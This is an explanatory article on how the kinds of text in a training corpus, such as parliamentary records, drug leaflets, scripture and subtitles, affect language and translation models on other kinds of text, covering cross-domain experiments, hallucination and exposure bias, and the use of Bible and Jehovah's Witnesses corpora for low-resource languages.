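# How the kinds of text in a training corpus shape a model's behaviour on other kinds of text

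## Genre, register and domain, and how a corpus can pass its habits to a model

A language model is a computer program that learns the patterns of a language from a large collection of text, called a corpus. Chatbots run on language models, and modern machine translation systems are closely related programs that learn from the same texts in two languages. No corpus is a neutral sample of a language, because each contains certain kinds of text, such as parliamentary speeches, legal acts, forum posts or news, in certain proportions. A model trained mostly on one kind will eventually be given another. Machine translation researchers faced this problem early because, for many pairs of languages, the only text available in large amounts came from a few institutions. They could train a system on one kind of text, use it on another and examine the errors. The same problem now arises for general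 language models, but their corpora are far larger and more mixed, so the influence of a single source is harder to isolate.

### Names for kinds of text

Machine translation researchers mostly speak of *domains*. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) say a domain is customarily defined as a corpus from a specific source, which may differ from other domains in topic, genre, style or level of formality. The minutes of one parliament are a domain, as are the drug leaflets of one medicines agency. This definition is practical but rather loose. Irvine, Morgan and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Machine Translation Errors in New Domains*, also use the word for genre and register, and admit that this usage is standard but imprecise. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) sort English text by source, but acknowledge that what a domain is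 "remains a matter of debate".

Researchers disagree about how much weight a text's source should have in defining its domain. A survey by Saunders (2021), *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation*, splits domain into provenance (where the text came from), topic and genre, and does not treat provenance as the only marker. People paste sentences from anywhere into free online translators, so the provenance of the input is often unknown, but its wording gives some evidence of its topic and genre. The dissertation *Toward domain-specific machine translation and quality estimation systems* (2026) defends the use of provenance, arguing that adapting a translation system depends more on vocabulary, phrasing and style than on subject matter, and that provenance is a reproducible stand-in for those features. Saunders's objection applies mainly to the text a system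 receives in use. Researchers usually know the source of the training text and can include or exclude text from that source, so provenance is more useful for tracing how training text influences a model.

A *genre* is a recognised kind of text, such as a sermon, a recipe or a news report. Kessler and colleagues (1997), in *Automatic Detection of Text Genre*, require that texts in a genre share a communicative purpose that shows in their form. Genre is separate from topic. Saunders points out that a company's job advertisement and its product specification may share much of their vocabulary and still belong to different genres. A *register* is a variety of language tied to a situation of use. According to Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, corpus linguists tend to say "register" and language-processing researchers "genre" for much the same categories. Some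 authors do distinguish them. *Can Humans Identify Domains?* (2024) uses genre because it stays constant across a complete text, while register and style may vary within one.

### Where parallel text comes from

To learn translation, a system needs a *parallel corpus*, which contains the same texts in two or more languages, aligned sentence by sentence. Such texts are scarce. In the lecture notes *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation*, Cho (2015) cites a count of about 375,000 new English-language books in 2004, of which some 14,400 were translations. Copyright protects most of those translations, and also the multilingual text that news agencies and shopping sites publish.

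Parliaments produce translated text as a by-product of their work. Canadian law requires the country's parliament to keep its proceedings in both French and English, professionals translate them, and anyone can obtain the result. The proceedings of the Canadian and European parliaments therefore became standard training data. Multilingual states and unions also have to publish their laws in each official language. Churches translate texts to reach believers, and in many small languages a Bible translation is one of the few long texts that exist.

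All of these sources are institutional, in that one organisation produces or edits the text under its own conventions. Cho cites well-formed sentences and diverse topics as advantages of parliamentary text, and his examples include a member of the European Parliament complaining that there is no Dutch television channel where the parliament sits. But the diversity of topics does not bring diversity of register, since even the complaint about television is a speech to a chamber.

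### Next-word prediction, perplexity and BLEU

A language model learns by predicting the next word (strictly the next token, which may be a piece of a word). Training repeatedly adjusts the model's numerical parameters to raise the probability of the word that actually follows. A translation model also takes the source sentence as input. Cho defines the probability of a translation as the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the source sentence and the words already written. A translation system therefore learns from its parallel corpus both which words correspond across the languages and how sentences in the target language are usually written. If the corpus contains only parliamentary debate, the system learns both from debate.

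General language models go through at least two stages of training. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a broad corpus. *Fine-tuning* comes later and uses a smaller set, usually of example inputs with the desired outputs. Developers sometimes also pretrain a finished model further on raw documents of a chosen kind, which is called *continued pretraining*.

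*Perplexity* measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so a perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens. One conventional model that Gururangan and colleagues trained had a perplexity of 6.8 on American court opinions and 28.4 on Reddit comments, although its corpus contained more than twice as much Reddit text as legal text. Some kinds of text are more predictable than others, so raw perplexities are a poor guide to how much a model has learned about each kind.

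*BLEU* scores a machine translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human reference translation. It takes the share of the output's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, that also occur in the reference, and combines the four shares in a geometric mean. A penalty for short output stops a system from scoring well with only a fragment. In Cho's example, the reference is a sentence about the speaker's fondness for llamas, and a system outputs only four consecutive words from its middle, "cute animal that lives". Every sequence in the output matches, but the length penalty reduces the score to about 6. Cho considers BLEU adequate for comparing similar systems but much less so for different ones. BLEU also marks down a correct translation in the wrong register in the same way as a mistranslation, because both depart from the words of the reference.

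### The mixture formula

If a corpus contains several kinds of text, one can write the output of a model as an average over them:

p(y | x) = Σ_g p(g | x) · p(y | x, g), with p(g | x) ∝ p(x | g) · p(g)

Here x is the input, y is a possible output and g is a kind of text. The term p(y | x, g) is the probability of the output if the input belongs to kind g. Its weight, p(g | x), is the probability that the input belongs to that kind. By Bayes' rule, the weight is proportional to p(x | g), the probability of the input within that kind of text, multiplied by p(g), that kind's share of the corpus. The weights add up to 1.

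An invented example shows how a genre's share of the corpus trades off against how likely the input is under that genre. Suppose that a corpus is 90% scripture and 10% everyday text. If an input is equally likely under both, scripture keeps a weight of 90%. If the input is 100 times likelier under everyday text, scripture contributes 0.9 × 1 and everyday text 0.1 × 100, so the weight of scripture falls to 0.9/10.9, or about 8%. Suppose also that for some word in the input, scripture has "behold" 80% of the time and "look" otherwise, while everyday text has "behold" only 1% of the time. The probability of "behold" is then 72% for the first input and under 8% for the second. A system that always outputs the likeliest word will write "behold" every time in the first case and never in the second, so its output can be more one-sided than its corpus.

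Inputs whose domain is ambiguous are common. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) observes that domain is not a property of individual sentences, since many are entirely neutral while others clearly indicate where they belong. "Where are you going?" could appear in scripture or in a kitchen conversation, and how a model treats such a sentence depends on each domain's share of the training corpus.

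*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same equation, with a hidden "concept" in place of g, to explain how language models pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Each example shifts weight towards the concept that the examples share. Gururangan and colleagues replaced g with the source of the text. They trained a model with a separate block of parameters, an "expert", for each of eight sources, and used Bayes' rule to calculate the experts' weights as the model read. For Reddit comments, the weights were around 80% Reddit, 11% general web text and 8% news. On eight other sources that were not in the training data, their largest model reached an average perplexity of 17.0 when the weights started from estimates on a sample of the new text, compared with 20.1 when all experts were weighted equally. Because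 the researchers built the formula into this model, the gain is evidence that such weighting is useful, but only indirect evidence that ordinary models do something similar.

In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained small models on artificial languages generated by 32 different grammars. One model was trained and tested without labels identifying the grammar. Given the first five symbols of a sequence, it completed the sequence grammatically 81% of the time. A second model had full labels on half of its training texts but none in the test. It scored zero after five symbols, 74% after ten, and 83% after 25, by which point the two models were about level. Their average error in predicting the next symbol was practically the same throughout. A model's ability to work out the kind of text from a short input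 evidently depends on how it was trained, and average prediction error, the usual measure of training success, can fail to show that this ability is missing.

The corpus share is also only a first guess at p(g). In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a language model on text with source labels and used Bayes' rule to rank the likely sources of a given sentence. They found that using the actual corpus shares as the prior favoured large sources too heavily, so they gave every source equal weight instead. The 90% in the invented example is therefore best read as showing only which way the corpus pulls the model, not how strongly.

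A more serious limit is that the formula describes a model that has learned its corpus exactly, an assumption Xie and colleagues state. It guarantees nothing about inputs unlike any training text. For these inputs, p(x | g) is close to zero under every kind, and the ratios that set the weights become meaningless. Experiments are needed to find out how a network behaves in such cases. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on eight datasets, nearly all of them images, with inputs further and further from the training data. The outputs tended to drift towards one constant answer, the best one to give without using the input. Exceptions included deliberately deceptive inputs. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) adds that networks with unbounded numerical outputs and no normalisation layers continue their last trend instead.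 It describes the constant answer as in some ways the more dangerous failure, because a plausible value arouses less suspicion.

The formula also treats each kind of text separately, which an ordinary network does not. When Gururangan and colleagues continued pretraining a conventional model on one new source, its perplexity fell on that source but rose on the older ones. Training on one kind of text had directly changed the model's behaviour on the others, even though the inputs were the same.

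### Four effects

A corpus can show through in a model's output in four ways, and a single bad sentence may display several of them.

*Missing knowledge* is the simplest case. Irvine and colleagues gave a system trained on Canadian parliamentary debates the French medical heading "mode et voie(s) d'administration", meaning "method and route(s) of administration". It produced "fashion and voie(s) of directors". The system copied "voie(s)" because the word never occurred in its training data. "Mode" did occur, but never with the translation "method". Reweighting the corpus would therefore not have helped with either word.

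The third error in that heading is a case of *fallback*, in which the model has the right answer available but produces the one typical of the most common kind of text in its training data. The training data included "administration" as a translation of the French word, but "directors" had a higher probability. Clearer context or a different mix of text can fix fallback, whereas missing knowledge requires new text. Irvine and colleagues could tell the two apart because their system stored its phrases in a searchable table. A neural network has no such table, so researchers have to distinguish them indirectly, for example by checking whether the right answer appears when the input contains stronger cues.

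The answer a model falls back on can be the one that was most common among similar training examples, which may be a small part of the whole set. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on trivia questions. When they labelled the training questions beyond the model's knowledge "I don't know", the model gave that reply more often as new questions became less familiar. When they used the same number of "I don't know" labels without tying them to unfamiliar questions, familiarity made no difference to how often the model gave that reply.

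With *carried-over style*, the content is right but the manner comes from the source. Keskar and colleagues used labels to control their model's style. Given the opening words "A knife", it wrote a scene of terror under the label "Horror" and a satisfied customer's verdict under "Reviews". In a model without such labels, the style depends on the input and the corpus.

*Carried-over stance* concerns what the output asserts, favours or takes for granted. A model that writes a greeting in the cadence of the King James Bible has carried over style. One that describes a protest in the terms used by the government that broke it up has probably carried over both style and stance. Stance is harder to trace than style because a source may include a claim to rebut it. Keskar and colleagues found that contradictory statements were often attributed to the same sources, since competing claims tend to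 appear in the same places, and they warned against treating such attributions as a measure of truth.

According to the mixture formula, style and stance should both fade as the input becomes less like the source they came from. If a stance persisted on inputs that didn't resemble the source at all, it would need another explanation. The obvious candidate is the parameters that all kinds of text share in an ordinary network.

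## Five German–English translators, each trained on one kind of text

Training a model on only one kind of text is the most direct way to find out how that text affects it. Koehn and Knowles did this in 2017 for translation from German into English. They trained one statistical and one neural system on each of five sources: European Union legislation, documents of the European Medicines Agency, manuals and interface text for open-source software (labelled IT), translations of the Koran, and film and television subtitles. They then tested every system on all five kinds of text. The mixture formula has only one term for each of these systems, so the weights cannot shift to another kind of text when the input changes.

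### The cross-domain scores

The statistical systems divided the German sentence into short phrases, looked up English candidates for each phrase in a table built from the corpus, and chose the combination that scored best as English. The neural systems generated the English one word at a time, using the whole German sentence.

The neural and statistical systems scored about the same on the kind of text they were trained on, averaging about 31 and 32 BLEU respectively. Across the 20 pairings of training text with a different kind of test text, they averaged only 3.9 and 6.8, and the neural system did worse than the statistical one in 17. For example, the neural system trained on medical text scored 39.4 on medical text but 3.9 on law, while the statistical system trained on medical text scored 10.2 on law.

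The translations of one subtitle line, "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you"), illustrate these scores. The neural system trained on software text produced "Switches to paused". The medical one produced the title and document number of an agency work programme for 2002. The Koran one produced "Take heed of your own souls", which is also a command to pay attention. The statistical system trained on medical text produced "Schaue by dich around". This is useless too, but anyone can see that it has failed, whereas a reader who knows no German has no reason to doubt "Take heed of your own souls".

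*Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models* (Aharoni and Goldberg, 2020) repeated the neural half of the experiment with cleaner data and a newer type of network, the Transformer. The BLEU scores are below, with one row per system and one column per kind of test text.

| Trained on | Law | Medical | IT | Subtitles | Koran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 59.0 | 21.7 | 13.1 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
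| Medical | 18.3 | 56.5 | 11.4 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| IT | 9.6 | 14.9 | 43.0 | 8.6 | 2.8 |
| Subtitles | 5.5 | 7.9 | 8.5 | 27.3 | 6.4 |
| Koran | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 15.9 |
| All five | 57.2 | 53.3 | 42.1 | 27.6 | 20.9 |

The Koran-trained system scored 15.9 on its own kind of text and 0.5 or less on the other four. It had far less training data than the other systems, so its low scores may not be due only to how much scripture differs from other writing. When Aharoni and Goldberg removed duplicates and allowed each sentence only one translation, the Koran corpus shrank from 533,128 sentence pairs to 17,982. The other four systems each had between about 220,000 and 500,000 pairs.

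Too little training data can produce the same symptoms without any change of domain. In a separate experiment, Koehn and Knowles trained an English–Spanish system on only 0.4 million words, which is probably about the size of the cleaned Koran corpus. The system scored 1.6 BLEU on news, while a statistical system trained on the same data scored 16.4. It translated a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election into fluent Spanish about a coordinating body for self-determination.

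The medical row is therefore better evidence about domain. That system was trained on 248,099 sentence pairs and did very well on medical text, yet it scored 1.9 on the Koran and 4.3 on subtitles. Outside their own domains, the medical and law systems did best on each other's text, which makes sense because both sources come from European Union institutions. The medical corpus contains sentences such as "The marketing authorisation was renewed on 22 May 2002", which could also appear in a legal act.

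### Why in-domain scores hid the problem

Researchers usually test a translation system on held-out sentences from the same source as its training text. If that source is drug leaflets, knowing their stock phrases helps the system's score as much as knowing German does. Aharoni and Goldberg also found that in two earlier versions of the five-domain data, including the original, some test sentences appeared in the training text, so a system could score well on them from memory. The development sets overlapped with the training text too. Researchers use these sets to choose which version of a system to keep, so the overlap favoured versions that had memorised more.

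Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a Transformer and a statistical system on the medical text alone. On medical text, the Transformer scored 61.5 BLEU and the statistical system 58.4. On the other four kinds of text, the Transformer averaged 11.7 and the statistical system 11.8. Neural systems had caught up with statistical ones out of domain since 2017, but the Transformer's lead on medical text did not carry over to the other kinds.

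Unfamiliar vocabulary explains only part of the fall. About 20% of the words in the IT test were missing from the medical training text, slightly more than in the Koran and subtitle tests, but the Transformer scored 17.1 on IT, 1.1 on the Koran and 3.4 on subtitles. The Koran and subtitles are also harder to score well on in general, since a Transformer trained on all five kinds of text reached only 15.9 and 18.5 on them, but this difficulty leaves most of the drop unexplained.

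### Fluent translations of the wrong thing

The averages were equal, but Müller and colleagues found a further difference when the main author judged 100 sentences per domain. The author did not know which system had produced each sentence, and human translations were mixed in as a check. The author rated adequacy (whether a translation conveys the content of the source) and fluency separately, and saw only the English when judging fluency.

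On Koran text, 36% of the neural translations were fluent, compared with 2% of the statistical ones, but the statistical translations were more adequate. Out of domain, the judge rated 84% of neural translations and 57% of statistical ones inadequate. Müller and colleagues call a translation a *hallucination* if it is at least partly fluent but inadequate, with content unrelated to the source. By this definition, 35% of the neural system's out-of-domain translations were hallucinations, and 4% of the statistical system's were. On medical text, the figures were 2% and 1%. The study was small, with one judge and a few hundred sentences, but a later evaluation with two other judges, described below, put the neural rate at 33–35%.

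The difference follows from how the systems work. A phrase-based system has to account for every piece of the source sentence, even if it can only copy a word across. A neural system is in effect an English language model that takes the German sentence as an additional input, and nothing in it ensures that the whole sentence is translated. If the German is unlike anything in training, the model can generate English largely without using it.

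In an example from Müller and colleagues, the medical system translated "Aber geh subtil dabei vor" ("But be subtle about it") as "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment", followed by a reference to section 5.2. Missing knowledge would explain a gap or an untranslated word, but here the system produced a sentence with both the style and the content of its training text.

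Other outputs start well but continue with a phrase from the system's training corpus. One legal sentence states that production in Turkey amounts to 1.3% of Chinese production. The medical system produced "1.3% of a Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cell", which names a cell line that drug manufacturers use.

### Exposure bias

The researchers chose the training text in these experiments, so there is little doubt that it caused the errors. How it did so is less certain. One explanation is *exposure bias*, a mismatch between how a network learns and how people use it.

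During training, the network predicts each English word from the German sentence and the correct English words before it, even if its own earlier predictions were wrong. Researchers call this teacher forcing. In use, there is no correct translation to supply, so the network continues from its own output. If its first word is wrong, it predicts every later word from text that contains an error, which never happened in training. The network may also have learned to rely too much on the preceding English words and too little on the German, because those English words were always correct in training and so were a very reliable guide to the next word.

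*On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (Wang and Sennrich, 2020) gives an example that fits this account. A system trained on medical text translated a sentence from the Koran, "So höre nicht auf die Ableugner" ("So do not heed those who deny the truth"), as "Do not drive or use machines". The German is a prohibition, so "Do not" was a reasonable start, but in a corpus of drug leaflets those words are often followed by a warning about driving.

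Wang and Sennrich tested the explanation with *minimum risk training*, a method that exposes the network to its own output. For each source sentence x, the network generates several candidate translations, four in this case. A loss Δ(ỹ, y) measures how far each candidate ỹ is from the reference translation y. Wang and Sennrich used 1 minus a sentence-level version of BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then reduces the expected loss, or risk:

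R = Σ_ỹ P(ỹ | x) · Δ(ỹ, y)

Suppose there are two candidates, a hallucination with a loss of 0.9 and a passable translation with a loss of 0.4. If the network gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the risk is 0.75. Reversing the probabilities lowers it to 0.55. Training pushes the network towards the lower risk, and so penalises whole sentences that have gone wrong, which teacher forcing never does.

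Wang and Sennrich trained systems on the medical text in the ordinary way, then continued with minimum risk training. Two native speakers of German judged 500 out-of-domain translations per system. The share of hallucinations fell from 35% to 29% without label smoothing, a technique that discourages extreme probabilities, and from 33% to 26% with it. Out-of-domain BLEU rose by 0.5 and 0.8 points while in-domain BLEU hardly changed, which suggests that exposure bias does more harm when the text is unfamiliar.

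For each out-of-domain sentence, they also compared the probabilities of the reference translation and a "distractor", a random medical sentence of the same length. The ordinary system gave the reference clearly higher probabilities only for the first few words. After that, the words of both were about equally probable, so the later probabilities would do little to penalise a translation that had started wrongly. Minimum risk training widened the gap. On medical text, the first few words of the reference had a much larger advantage, so a bad start was less likely.

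This pattern also explains the older puzzle of why translation quality often declines when a system considers more candidates. Translation systems usually use beam search, which keeps several partial translations and extends the most probable ones. A hallucination tends to have an improbable beginning and a probable continuation, so a wider search is more likely to keep it past the opening words. In the ordinary system with label smoothing, hallucinations rose from 27% with one candidate to 39% with 50. With minimum risk training, the increase was smaller, from 24% to 32%.

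These experiments support exposure bias as a partial cause of the hallucinations, most of which remained after minimum risk training. The method exposes the network to its own output, but it also replaces a word-by-word objective with one that scores the whole sentence, so some of the improvement could come from the new objective.

### Weak encoding and memorised sentences

In a rival account, the fault arises earlier, in the network's representation of the source sentence. Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, froze the parameters of an English–German system trained on a standard news-translation dataset. They then trained a small probe on each layer to predict the right German words from that layer's contents. On a test set of transcribed talks, the probe on the first layer, where each word has a vector but no context yet, was right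 39.0% of the time, but only 28.6% of the time for sentences whose translations the system went on to hallucinate. After six more layers, the figures were 43.4% and 31.5%, so most of the gap was already present at the first layer. The five-domain data showed a similar first-layer gap, about 15 percentage points on average.

Yan and colleagues also implicate cross-attention, the component that links each output word to the source words. When they removed it from a layer of the output side, the difference between hallucinated and ordinary sentences nearly disappeared. That result is hard to interpret, because removing it from the last layer cut accuracy on the full test set from 68.0% to 5.4%, which left little room for a difference.

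The probing evidence is also correlational. Yan and colleagues automatically labelled an output a hallucination if it shared almost no words with the reference translation, and they scored the probe against the words of the same reference. A very free reference would therefore make a sound translation count as a hallucination and also lower the probe's score. Still, the two accounts are compatible, because a poor representation of the source could explain why the first words go wrong, and exposure bias could explain why the system does not recover.

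Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, link hallucinations instead to the training examples. They measured how far a model had memorised each training sentence by comparing its translations of the sentence with and without that sentence in the training set. They then inserted common words, one at a time, at the start of the source sentences. At least one of these insertions caused a hallucination in 42 of the 100 most memorised sentences, compared with 2 of 100 others chosen at random.

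Their second experiment added 21,000 mismatched sentence pairs to a corpus of 160,000. When the mismatched pairs reused a few target sentences for many unrelated source sentences, the model translated a German sentence about avoiding an unpleasant situation as a fluent line about a footballer's victory. The original five-domain corpora contained a lot of repetition, so memorisation may well have contributed to the strange outputs of 2017. It can't have been the main cause of the low scores, because the scores stayed low after Aharoni and Goldberg removed the duplicates.

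### The same test on pretrained models

Each of the five-domain systems described so far learned both languages from a single source. Developers now usually start from a model that has already been trained on many kinds of text, and the internal representations of such models reflect the differences between those kinds. Aharoni and Goldberg took 10,000 English sentences, 2,000 from each of the five sources, and had an algorithm sort them into five groups using only the internal representations of BERT, a pretrained language model. About 88% of the sentences landed in a group dominated by their own source, although neither BERT nor the algorithm was given source labels. With GPT-2, a next-word predictor, the figure was 70%. The misplaced sentences were short, averaging 12 tokens compared with 20 overall, and many of the errors were understandable, such as grouping the subtitle line "Joseph,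 go in peace, and the Lord be with you" with sentences from the Koran.

*Salute the Classic* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) repeated the cross-domain test with Llama 2, a general language model pretrained mostly on English, with a little German. They fine-tuned copies of it on Aharoni and Goldberg's data, one domain per copy. The law-trained copy with 7 billion parameters scored 62.0 on law, about 3 points above a conventional translation system, and the copies also did better than conventional systems out of domain. The domain gap was smaller but still large. The largest loss Pang and colleagues report was 40 points, from training on the Koran and testing on law. Subtracting that from the law-trained copy's score gives about 22, whereas Aharoni and Goldberg's Koran system scored 0.2 on law.

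The errors had also changed. In one subtitle line, a speaker says that the only way to help a woman is to examine the "Tatort", or crime scene. The medical-trained copy wrote "the scene of the accident" but translated the rest of the sentence correctly. Pang and colleagues note that "accident" is common in medical text. They classify the error as a hallucination, but it is too close to the source to meet Müller and colleagues' definition and looks more like fallback. The copy trained on software text wrote "crime scene", which it presumably learned in pretraining, since the term is unlikely to appear in software manuals. Fine-tuning on medical text would then have made another word more probable without erasing the right one. The Koran-trained copy omitted the scene entirely, producing "If you do not, you will not be able to help her". These are selected examples, though, and Pang and colleagues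 do not count how often each type of error occurs.

A larger Llama 2, with 13 billion parameters, scored higher both in and out of domain, but a gap between the two remained. Specialisation was less necessary with the larger model, since one copy trained on all five kinds of text beat the specialists in four domains and trailed the Koran specialist by only 0.3 points.

General models with no domain training do not collapse on these tests. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested seven such models, since superseded, on the same five kinds of text in *How Well Do Large Reasoning Models Translate?*. GPT-4o scored 41.9 on medical text, 39.0 on law, 37.2 on IT, 29.6 on subtitles and 17.7 on the Koran. It did slightly better than Aharoni and Goldberg's specialists on the Koran and subtitles and much worse on medicine and law. Translations completely unrelated to the source made up less than 0.3% of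 the errors found in any model's output. DeepSeek-V3, one of the seven models, judged the translations, but hallucinations as frequent as those of 2019 would have been hard to miss. Some of the test sentences may also have been in the models' pretraining data, as all five sources are public.

The specialists' remaining lead in law and medicine may partly reflect BLEU's reliance on matching the wording of a reference translation, which Ye and colleagues consider a particular problem in fields with fixed terminology. A system trained on European legislation reproduces its phrasing, which raises the system's score on a test drawn from the same source. On other text, the same phrasing would count as style carried over from the training data.

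Researchers still use the five-domain set, for instance in *PAMT* (2026), a paper on training translation models by reinforcement learning. In the newest comparable test, *EnSiTa* (2026), Ranathunga, de Silva and colleagues trained and tested systems for English, Sinhala and Tamil on up to 11 kinds of text, including the Bible, government documents, news and subtitles. Systems trained from scratch scored lower out of domain the more the vocabulary of the training and test domains differed (correlation −0.56). The relationship was weaker for pretrained models.

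Narrow training could also damage an ability that a pretrained model already had. Ranathunga and colleagues fine-tuned NLLB-600M, a pretrained translation model, on increasing amounts of Bible text and tested it on a general benchmark. Going from 1,000 to 25,000 verses lowered its score by 7.2 points on chrF++, which measures overlap in characters and words on a scale of 0 to 100. The same increase in government text lowered the score by 2.1 points, while news, subtitles and Wikipedia text did no harm. Domains that differed more from the others tended to do more damage.

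A small general model, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, showed no such loss. It could barely translate these languages before this training, and every kind of text, even the Bible, improved its general score. Among models already specialised for translation, size offered some protection. After light fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter TranslateGemma lost about 3 points on the general benchmark, while the 12-billion-parameter version lost none.

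## Translation for languages whose written record is mostly scripture

In July 2018, Google Translate users were sharing English prophecies that the service had produced from meaningless input. In an example from Motherboard, Vice's technology site, typing "dog" 19 times and translating it from Maori produced a message about the Doomsday Clock, the end times and the return of Jesus. Repeating "ag" and translating it from Somali produced sentences about cubits and the sons of Gershon, a clan in the Old Testament. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Translate's AI Is Rendering Gibberish Into Spooky Religious Prophecies*, says the language in the second example was Irish.

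Some users blamed demons, and others suspected that Google had trained the system on private messages. Google denied this, but its spokesperson would not say whether the training data included religious texts. Alexander Rush of Harvard suspected that the neural system was hallucinating. Sean Colbath of BBN Technologies said that Somali, Hawaiian and Maori have far less translated text than larger languages, and that Google might have filled the gap with the Bible. In that case, he said, the model perhaps "barfs out a piece of its training". Some of the Somali outputs resembled particular verses in Exodus and Numbers.

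Macduff Hughes, the head of Google Translate, gave Google's explanation in an interview with The Verge the following January (Vincent, 2019, *Google’s head of translation on fighting bias in language*). Hughes said the usual reason was a large amount of religious text in the training data. For some languages, the first translated material his team found was the Bible. A model given gibberish outputs something common in the target-language side of its training data, which was English in these cases. Hughes said a model trained on legal documents would have produced legalese, and one trained on flight manuals, flight instructions.

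This account fits the mixture formula. The word "dog" repeated 19 times gives no clue to the kind of text it came from. If the input is about equally improbable under every kind, each kind's weight is its share of the corpus. English text paired with French comes from many sources, so no single kind has most of the weight. English text paired with Maori was probably far more religious. The formula is not reliable for input this strange, but networks whose output tends towards a constant on unfamiliar input would behave in much the same way. Choosing the most likely output then exaggerates the imbalance. Hughes described the same exaggeration with ordinary input, where a system may refer to an occupation as male every time if 60 to 70% of the training examples do.

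The evidence for this case is Hughes's statement and the resemblance to certain verses. Scripture alone cannot account for every output. The Maori prophecy mentions the Doomsday Clock, which dates from 1947, so it probably draws partly on modern religious writing. Not all nonsense input produced religious output. When Motherboard entered an English question with misplaced spaces and set the source language to Somali, the result was "It is a great way to make it so much better."

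### The Bible and JW300 as training data

Hutchinson (2024), in *Modeling the Sacred*, explains why language researchers use the Bible so often. It exists in over 2,000 languages, translators take great care over it, and it is often free to use. Its numbered verses also make translations easy to align. Hutchinson examined 88 papers that mention the Bible and found that 48% concerned at least one Indigenous language.

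The other large religious source is JW300, a corpus from the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses, a Christian denomination. It has around 100,000 sentences in each of about 300 languages, mostly from the magazines *Watchtower* and *Awake!*. The magazines include lifestyle and opinion columns, so JW300 covers more of modern life than the Bible does, though all of it comes from one organisation. Masakhane, a grassroots network that builds language technology for Africa, trained translation systems on JW300 until 2023, when it received legal advice that this breached copyright. The Jehovah's Witnesses refused its request for permission.

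Developers can also end up training on scripture without choosing to. The MADLAD-400 dataset comes from a general web crawl. An audit of a preliminary version, which covered 498 languages, found significant amounts of Bible text in 141 of them and Jehovah's Witnesses text in 37.

### From religious text to news in 16 African languages

*A Few Thousand Translations Go A Long Way!* (Adelani, Alabi and colleagues, 2022) measured how well religious text prepares a model to translate news. It covered 16 African languages, each with at least a million speakers. The religious corpora ranged from 8,000 verses for Ghomálá', a language of Cameroon, to 872,000 sentence pairs for Swahili. Most languages had only 2,000 to 7,000 pairs of news sentences for training.

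The researchers first fine-tuned M2M-100, a pretrained translation model with 418 million parameters, on religious text alone. Every resulting model did much worse on news than on religious text. BLEU was 95.5% lower for translation into Ghomálá' and 93.5% lower for Bambara and Luo, which had about 30,000 verses each. It was 67 to 71% lower for isiZulu, Swahili and Setswana, which had at least 667,000 pairs each.

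Adelani and colleagues attribute the smaller losses to the larger amount of data, but the kind of data also differed. The three languages with the largest losses had only the Bible, while the other three had JW300, which includes magazine articles, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the data's size from that of its variety. The smallest loss, 59.3%, was for Nigerian Pidgin, which had only 23,000 sentence pairs but is very close to English.

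The errors are easy to recognise as biblical. One Luganda sentence says that Murasaki Shikibu wrote the world's first full novel. The model trained on religious text translated it as "And Murshach Shikib writes a full scroll of the first in all the earth." The translation keeps most of the meaning, but the novel has become a scroll, and the sentence opens with "And", as many Bible verses do. In a translation from Bambara to French, a political transition resting on three pillars became a power resting on three locusts. After further training that included news, the model wrote "book" instead of "scroll" and no longer mentioned locusts.

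For Bambara, Igbo and Swahili, M2M-100 fine-tuned on only about 2,500 pairs of news sentences outperformed systems trained from scratch on news plus 28,000, 415,000 and 872,000 religious pairs respectively. M2M-100 was already pretrained, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of domain.

M2M-100 averaged 15.4 BLEU on translation into the African languages after fine-tuning on news, and 15.2 after fine-tuning on news and the larger religious corpora together. When the researchers followed the mixed training with another round on news alone, the average rose to 16.7. Setswana, with 870,000 pairs from JW300, went from 24.7 with news alone to 31.9 with all the stages. Luo, for which the only religious text was the Bible, went from 11.5 to 12.0. A model can evidently learn something about a language from religious text, provided that its training ends with the kind of text it will have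 to translate.

### Adding a few hundred everyday sentences

Guinea-Bissau Creole, also called Kiriol, is the everyday language of Guinea-Bissau, with about 350,000 native speakers and 1.5 million others. Rowe, Gow-Smith and Hepple (2025) collected 38,578 sentences or short passages in Kiriol, Portuguese and English for *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain*. Of these, 29,876 came from the Bible, 6,880 from *Watchtower*, and 1,603 from a dictionary's example sentences about subjects such as food, family and work. The researchers set aside 1,000 of the dictionary sentences for testing.

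Translation models trained from scratch on the Bible and *Watchtower*, with no pretrained model to supply other kinds of text, scored about 20 BLEU on unseen Bible verses, 8 on unseen *Watchtower* passages and 4.23 on dictionary sentences. Each figure is an average over translation between Kiriol and English and between Kiriol and Portuguese, in both directions.

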